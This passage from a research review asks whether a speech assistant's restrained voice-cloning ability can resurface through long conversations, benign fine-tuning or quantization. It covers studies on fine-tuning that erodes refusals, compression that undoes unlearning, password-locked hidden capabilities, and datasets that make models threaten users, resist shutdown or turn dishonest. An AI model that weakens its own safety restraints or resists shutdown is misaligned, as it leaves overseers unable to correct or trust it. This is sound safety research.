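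Later research found the problem in other models too, but not always with the same outcome. According to the literature review in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), in several model architectures compliance with instructions falls as conversations get longer, and models may eventually return to their default behaviour. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses the idea that models talking without a human settle into the character that training reinforced most. A model's voice could also drift towards the user's or towards one that training reinforced.

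### The topic can matter more than the length

Length alone does not explain why text models leave their default character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They recorded each model's internal activity while it played many different characters, from consultant to ghost, and while it answered in its default character. They then subtracted the average activity for the played characters from the average for the default one. The result is a direction they call the Assistant Axis, and a model's position along it shows how close the model is to its default character.

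Other language models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models being tested stayed close to their default when they helped with coding or writing, but moved far from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about the nature of AI. The difference came from the subject, since all the conversations had the same maximum length.

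The content of the user's latest message predicted 53–77% of the variation in the model's position in its next reply, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. This is consistent with each message largely setting the model's position afresh, instead of pushing it a little further each time. However, users choose their messages in response to what came before, so a conversation can still build up gradually.

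Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its assistant character. They also found a way to hold it in place. If the model's activity h has too low a value along the axis v, they raise that value to a minimum τ:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along the axis. With v of length 1, a position of 2 and a minimum of 5, the formula adds 3v and brings the position up to 5. A position of 6 stays as it is. In tests with prompts designed to make the model adopt a harmful character, this reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering its general abilities.

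The finding suggests that a caller's emotional state may affect how far a speech model's voice shifts. The long-session study did not examine this, since its ten topics were all relaxed, such as cooking, house plants and day trips. An upset or angry caller might shift a model's voice more in two minutes than a relaxed chat does in ten.

### Released ability or plain degradation

The long-session study does not show that any model began to copy its user. Raon-SpeechChat's late drift and PersonaPlex's drift in its final minute are mostly degradation. PersonaPlex's earlier drift is more ambiguous because the model had lost its voice prompt but could still speak fairly clearly. Moshi is the best candidate for a released ability because its words stayed intact, although its voice changed much less.

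The published scores cannot settle the matter, because similarity to the starting voice reveals almost nothing about similarity to the user. If a clip has similarity a to the starting voice, and the starting voice has similarity b to the user's, then the clip's similarity to the user can be anywhere between

ab − √(1 − a²)√(1 − b²) and ab + √(1 − a²)√(1 − b²).

If a is 0.284, PersonaPlex's final score, and we assume b is 0.10, the similarity between the model's voice and the user's could be anywhere from −0.93 to 0.98, so the model could have sounded almost exactly like the user or nothing like them.

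Kim and colleagues could decide between these by measuring similarity to the user's voice in their existing recordings. Their simulated user always had the same voice, so they would need only one more reference. They should also compare the clips with several voices that were not in the conversation, because distorted speech might move closer to all of them. The conversations with GPT-Live-1 could show whether the drift follows a change of user, as long as GPT-Live-1's voice differs from the first user's.

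A model could also settle into a new voice that belongs to neither speaker. That would still be a released ability, but comparing the model's voice with the user's would not reveal it. A method from *SceneTTS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for dubbing drama, would suit this case. Speech synthesisers can lose a character's voice gradually or suddenly over a long dialogue, and the benchmark detects this by grouping all of a character's lines by how alike they sound. If a model's late clips formed a tight group away from its original voice, it would have switched to another stable voice, whereas scattered clips would mean its control of the voice had failed.

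## Whether harmless changes to the model bring the ability back

Fine-tuning and compression change a model's weights, unlike noise and long conversations. If such a change weakens the restraint on a model's voice, it does so in every later conversation. Nobody appears to have measured how often an assistant switches voice before and after such a change. The evidence comes instead from speech models that developers deliberately taught to clone voices, and from harmless changes that released other suppressed abilities.

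### From one voice to many in six hours

A team at Nvidia made PersonaPlex by fine-tuning Moshi, which speaks in a single voice, for six hours on eight A100 graphics processors. According to the paper *PersonaPlex*, the speaker similarity between a supplied voice and the model's speech rose from 0.10 to 0.57.

The team used speech synthesisers to make 2,250 hours of training dialogues in many voices. Each dialogue began with a voice sample on the assistant's own channel, so the model could clone the voice by continuing to speak in it. The training loss covered only the dialogue after the sample, so training rewarded the model for using the sample rather than reproducing it.

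Moshi was probably already close to having the ability before the fine-tuning. The fine-tuning run covered at most 36,000 hours of audio, counting repeats, less than half as much as Moshi's own last training stage. That stage had also continued to train Moshi to predict strangers' voices on the user's channel, so the fine-tuning may only have had to extend this skill to the assistant's channel.

But the training data contained examples of cloning, so the model may have recovered an old ability or learned a new one. The starting score of 0.10 doesn't help distinguish the two, because it shows only that Moshi's voice was unlike the samples. Three other assistants with fixed voices scored between 0.00 and 0.07.

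Training on a quarter of the data, about 36,000 dialogues, gave a similarity of 0.54. This looks like recovery of an existing ability, but that many dialogues might also be enough to teach a new one. The rest of the data may have added little because the training speech was itself an imperfect copy of the voice samples. The team switched to a more consistent synthesiser for the released version and credits this change for its higher score of 0.65. A better test would be to run the same fine-tuning on a model pretrained on a single speaker. If that model needed far more data, Moshi must already have had most of the ability.

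Mikheev, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models*, using a model that generates video with sound. The original model used an arbitrary voice for each clip. They placed a short recording of a speaker before the audio to be generated, and added one small layer that feeds in an embedding of the speaker's voice. After a short fine-tuning run, the larger version of the model matched the supplied recordings more closely than five existing cloning systems did, according to three verification networks. This result is just as ambiguous, because they also updated the model's existing weights.

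Both teams set out to produce cloning. Their results suggest that it is easy to add on purpose, but they do not show how often a harmless change would release it.

### Refusals after ordinary fine-tuning

Studies of refusals provide more evidence about whether harmless changes can release an ability by accident. An early study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), fine-tuned two chat models on popular collections of ordinary instructions and answers, then used GPT-4 to judge how often the models gave harmful answers to harmful requests.

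| Model | Harmless training data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

LLaVA-Instruct teaches a text model to answer questions about images, so the training that made the model in the last row multimodal also made it more likely to give harmful answers. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data helped only partly. With 250 to 1,000 such examples mixed into Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave harmful answers about 20–22% of the time.

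Fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples can be enough to weaken a model's refusals. Guo and colleagues tested this on models that had refused every harmful request in their test. Even when they chose the examples that conflicted least with the models' safety training, more than 52% of harmful requests succeeded afterwards. The damage can also come suddenly. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* cites earlier studies in which models stayed stable for several training steps and then failed quickly, as one would expect if each step reduced a safety margin.

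Speech models have the same weakness, as Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) found in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*. They fine-tuned three models on random samples from a collection of harmless spoken questions, then played the models harmful requests.

| Model | Harmful answers before | After 25% of the data | After 50% | After 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.6% | 5.4% | 2.9% | 32.7% |
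| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7% | 13.9% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | 5.2% | 12.3% | 11.0% |

Kimi-Audio became slightly safer with half of the data and much less safe with three quarters, so one successful run does not reliably predict the next. Its rate reached 87% when the researchers selected the harmless examples most similar to harmful requests, but a company would have no reason to choose its data that way.

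Roh and colleagues froze the part of each model that encodes sound, so the damage must have occurred in the language model behind it. They found that the fine-tuned models still detected harmful content internally but no longer acted on it. A written safety instruction in the prompt brought the rate of harmful answers close to zero. They scored only the text of the answers, so their experiments do not show whether any model's voice changed.

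### Whose voices the new data contain

Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data directly trains a model not to refuse, because nearly every request in the data gets a helpful answer. Its effect on the model's voice could vary with the recordings used. Fine-tuning should strengthen the model's restriction to the approved voice if a company records its training dialogues in that voice, but calls handled by dozens of employees would train the assistant to speak in dozens of voices. The transcripts could be identical in both cases, so checking them would not reveal the difference.

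The refusal results give a rough idea of how much fine-tuning could weaken a voice restraint. Fine-tuning on Alpaca multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by about 8 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and about 64 for Llama-2. If an assistant switched voice in one conversation out of 100,000, the same factors would raise the rate to about one in 12,500 or one in 1,600. A voice restraint could weaken much less than this, or not at all. Even at the higher rate, a test of 1,000 conversations would probably contain no switches.

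### Side effects that reviewers miss

Even a careful reading of the training data may not be enough to predict how it will change a model. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find 6,575 small datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in other contexts. The datasets covered eight behaviours, such as threatening the user, resisting shutdown and answering as if it were the nineteenth century. In one case, training on everyday questions made a model respond to criticism with repetitive apologies. The search used a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but 72% of the datasets also had their effect on all five other models they tried.

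They then asked 21 machine-learning researchers to predict the effects of some of the datasets. In 63% of trials, the researchers named a behaviour that the dataset caused. Random guessing would have been right in 50%, because many datasets caused several of the eight behaviours. One of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models was right in 86%.

Ye and colleagues searched for datasets with these effects, so the datasets are not benign shifts, and the size of the collection is little evidence of how often a company would use such data by chance. The effects were also often modest, and some did not recur when the researchers repeated the training. But Ye and colleagues cite a similar accident, in which a business-skills dataset that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7 turned out to make the model more dishonest.

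In the prediction test, 67% of the 64 datasets made the model more likely to express resistance to being shut down, although the search had optimised most of them for something else. Ye and colleagues think this happened because fine-tuning made the model more likely to engage with questions that it used to answer with disclaimers or stock refusals. If they are right, small fine-tuning runs may often loosen restraints in general, at least in a model of that size.

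### Compression and "unlearned" text

Compression provides cleaner evidence of recovery than fine-tuning, because it involves no new examples from which a model could relearn an ability. Quantization, a common form of compression, stores each weight with fewer bits. In a simple version,

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1),

where w is a weight, N is the number of bits and max|w| is the size of the largest weight in the group. If the largest weight is 200, the step Δ is 25 with four bits and about 1.56 with eight. Suppose that unlearning has lowered a weight from 30 to 27. Four-bit rounding turns both values into 25, so the change disappears. Eight-bit rounding turns them into about 29.7 and 26.6, so the change survives.

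Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested this on a model that could recite the Harry Potter novels. They applied several unlearning methods, then scored how closely the model's continuations of passages from the books matched the original text. Some of the results are below, and higher scores mean closer matches.

| Model | Uncompressed | 8-bit | 4-bit |
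|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | Not reported | 13.6 |
| Unlearned by gradient ascent, with a penalty for departing from the original model | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Unlearned by preference training, with continued practice on related text | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |

Across the methods that tried to preserve the model's other knowledge, the model retained on average 21% of what it should have forgotten, and 83% after 4-bit compression.

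Compression did not raise the score of the retrained model, which serves as a control, so compression brings the text back only if the weights still contain it. Gradient ascent without protection for other knowledge also kept the score at zero after compression, but only because that training had ruined the model.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that unlearning changes the weights too little to survive 4-bit rounding. This can be at most part of the explanation, because small changes spread over many weights normally survive coarse rounding, as Yuan and Yuan (2026) argue in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*. For example, if unlearning lowers many weights by 3 and the rounding step is 25, about 12% of them cross a rounding boundary and fall by 25 each, so the average change is still 3.

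They traced much of the problem to the software that Zhang and colleagues had used for unlearning. It stored the weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values in this format are about 0.0001 apart. A typical training step changed a weight of that size by about 0.00001, so the software rounded it back to its old value every time. Near 0.001, neighbouring values are much closer together, so the same step had an effect.

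During unlearning, 83–95% of the weights stayed frozen, and almost all the weights that changed were close to zero. Some 4-bit formats round such weights to zero or to a few tiny values, which undoes most of the unlearning.

Yuan and Yuan confirmed this by changing only how the software rounded. They had it round up or down at random, with probabilities that kept the average correct. On a collection of news articles, random rounding lowered the score after 4-bit compression from 30.2 to 0.09. Both versions had forgotten more than they should have by that point, so it is fairer to compare them at an earlier stage of unlearning. At that stage, compression raised the score by 24.9 points with ordinary rounding and by 2.1 with random rounding. They saw a similar loss in a model they had trained to refuse requests, so the problem can affect restraints as well as unlearning.

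Other unlearning results vary widely. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit compression raised the Harry Potter score from 0 to 71 for the SimNPO method. The score fell from about 11 to 8 for RMU, which disrupts the network's internal representations. *KUDA* (2026), which introduces another method that alters internal representations, reports no consistent recovery at four or eight bits. But Yuan and Yuan saw severe recovery with RMU in a one-billion-parameter model trained with the faulty rounding, so the choice of method alone does not prevent recovery.

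Developers can also train for robustness. Zhang and colleagues used a higher learning rate on only the parts of the network most involved in the unwanted text. Combined with preference training, this kept the Harry Potter score at zero after compression, but combined with another method, it reduced the model's score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that training to make forgetting less sensitive to small changes in the weights reduced recovery with little loss of other knowledge.

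### Erased images that return

Image generators can regain erased abilities through further training. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) used seven methods to erase concepts from Stable Diffusion, then fine-tuned the model on randomly chosen images of the same general kind. For example, after erasing 100 celebrities, they fine-tuned on pictures of other celebrities. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased person or object in the model's images when the researchers prompted for it.

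| Erasure method | Celebrities, before → after fine-tuning | Objects, before → after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0.0% → 35.5% |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 83.1% → 91.3% |
| SHS | 7.5% → 89.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% |

The model could not have learned the erased celebrities' faces from the new pictures, because none of the pictures included them. This makes the result much better evidence of recovery than PersonaPlex's. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, just 20 training steps were enough to bring them back.

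The new images were somewhat related to the erased ones, since drawing one celebrity uses much the same skills as drawing another. Suriyakumar and colleagues proved that, in a simplified linear model, some recovery is inevitable if the new training signal overlaps at all with the erased concept. Training on less related subjects might therefore restore less of the erased concept.

UCE held up well on both tasks. It edits the weights that connect words to images, so that the model treats a celebrity's name as something general, such as "a person". This works for concepts tied to particular words, but it was far less effective against unsafe content, which appeared in 65% of the relevant tests before fine-tuning and 67% after. A user's voice has no name in the prompt, so this edit has no obvious equivalent in a voice assistant.

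The researchers also noticed erased concepts appearing when nobody had requested them. In one example, a model from which cars had been erased drew a car when asked for an aeroplane. Erased concepts appeared unrequested on at least one task with four of the seven methods, including UCE. This is the closest parallel in these experiments to an assistant that starts using the wrong voice.

### Abilities hidden behind a password

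In most of these experiments, researchers can only estimate how much of an ability remained hidden. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding a known ability. They trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a weaker model, so the score with the password showed how much ability there was to recover. They then fine-tuned the models without the password.

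On tasks that required long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from one field also usually raised performance in others, even when each field had its own password.

These demonstrations were meant to elicit the hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues also tested something closer to accidental release by fine-tuning the models on the weaker model's answers, which raised scores slightly on two of the four tasks. Training that does not demonstrate the hidden ability can therefore release a little of it, but far less than training that does.

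The locks may have been unusually easy to open, because the models had to learn only a simple rule about the password and the researchers had trained them to be especially good at the hidden task. Jain and colleagues' wrapper finding also suggests that a restraint added by fine-tuning can be superficial. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models that were locked from the start. These models could still be unlocked, but it took two to four times as much data.

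By comparison, PersonaPlex provides little evidence of how little fine-tuning Moshi needs to start cloning voices, because its smallest training run used tens of thousands of dialogues. If ten dialogues were enough, that would be strong evidence that Moshi could already clone voices, but if it took thousands, fine-tuning probably taught the model a good deal.

### Which results apply to voices

The image and text experiments are about knowledge stored in the weights, such as a face or a passage from a novel. A voice assistant doesn't need stored knowledge to clone a user's voice, because it hears that voice in the conversation. The image and text results are more relevant to speaker unlearning, and it would be easy to check whether compression brings back the voices that Kim and colleagues trained VoiceBox to forget.

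Refusals are a better comparison for assistants, since a model that refuses a request may still be able to fulfil it. The main difference is that ordinary fine-tuning data regularly trains the model to comply with requests, but trains it to use the wrong voice only if the recordings contain other voices. Harmless fine-tuning is therefore a more predictable threat to refusals than to the assistant's voice.

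Compression could affect a voice restraint that training created through very small changes to the weights. Kyutai used a low learning rate in Moshi's last training stage, and Yuan and Yuan found that low rates can increase the effect of compression. When they halved the rate in one run, the removed text also returned strongly in a 4-bit format where very little had returned before. This would matter for Moshi only if the training software also froze most of the weights. Eight-bit compression looks much safer because it barely changed the results in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

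Like noise, compression may weaken the ability as well as the restraint on it. Before any unlearning, compressing the Harry Potter model to four bits lowered its score from 99.8 to 85.3.

Fine-tuning a model like PersonaPlex could also weaken the restraint if the company left out the voice prompt. The model might learn to take its voice from the new training data and rely less on the prompt.

Researchers could measure the effect of compression by repeating Kyutai's test of Moshi, with its 100 hours of conversation, on the original model and on 8-bit and 4-bit copies. They could use the same simulated users and add a recording of Moshi's actor as a reference.
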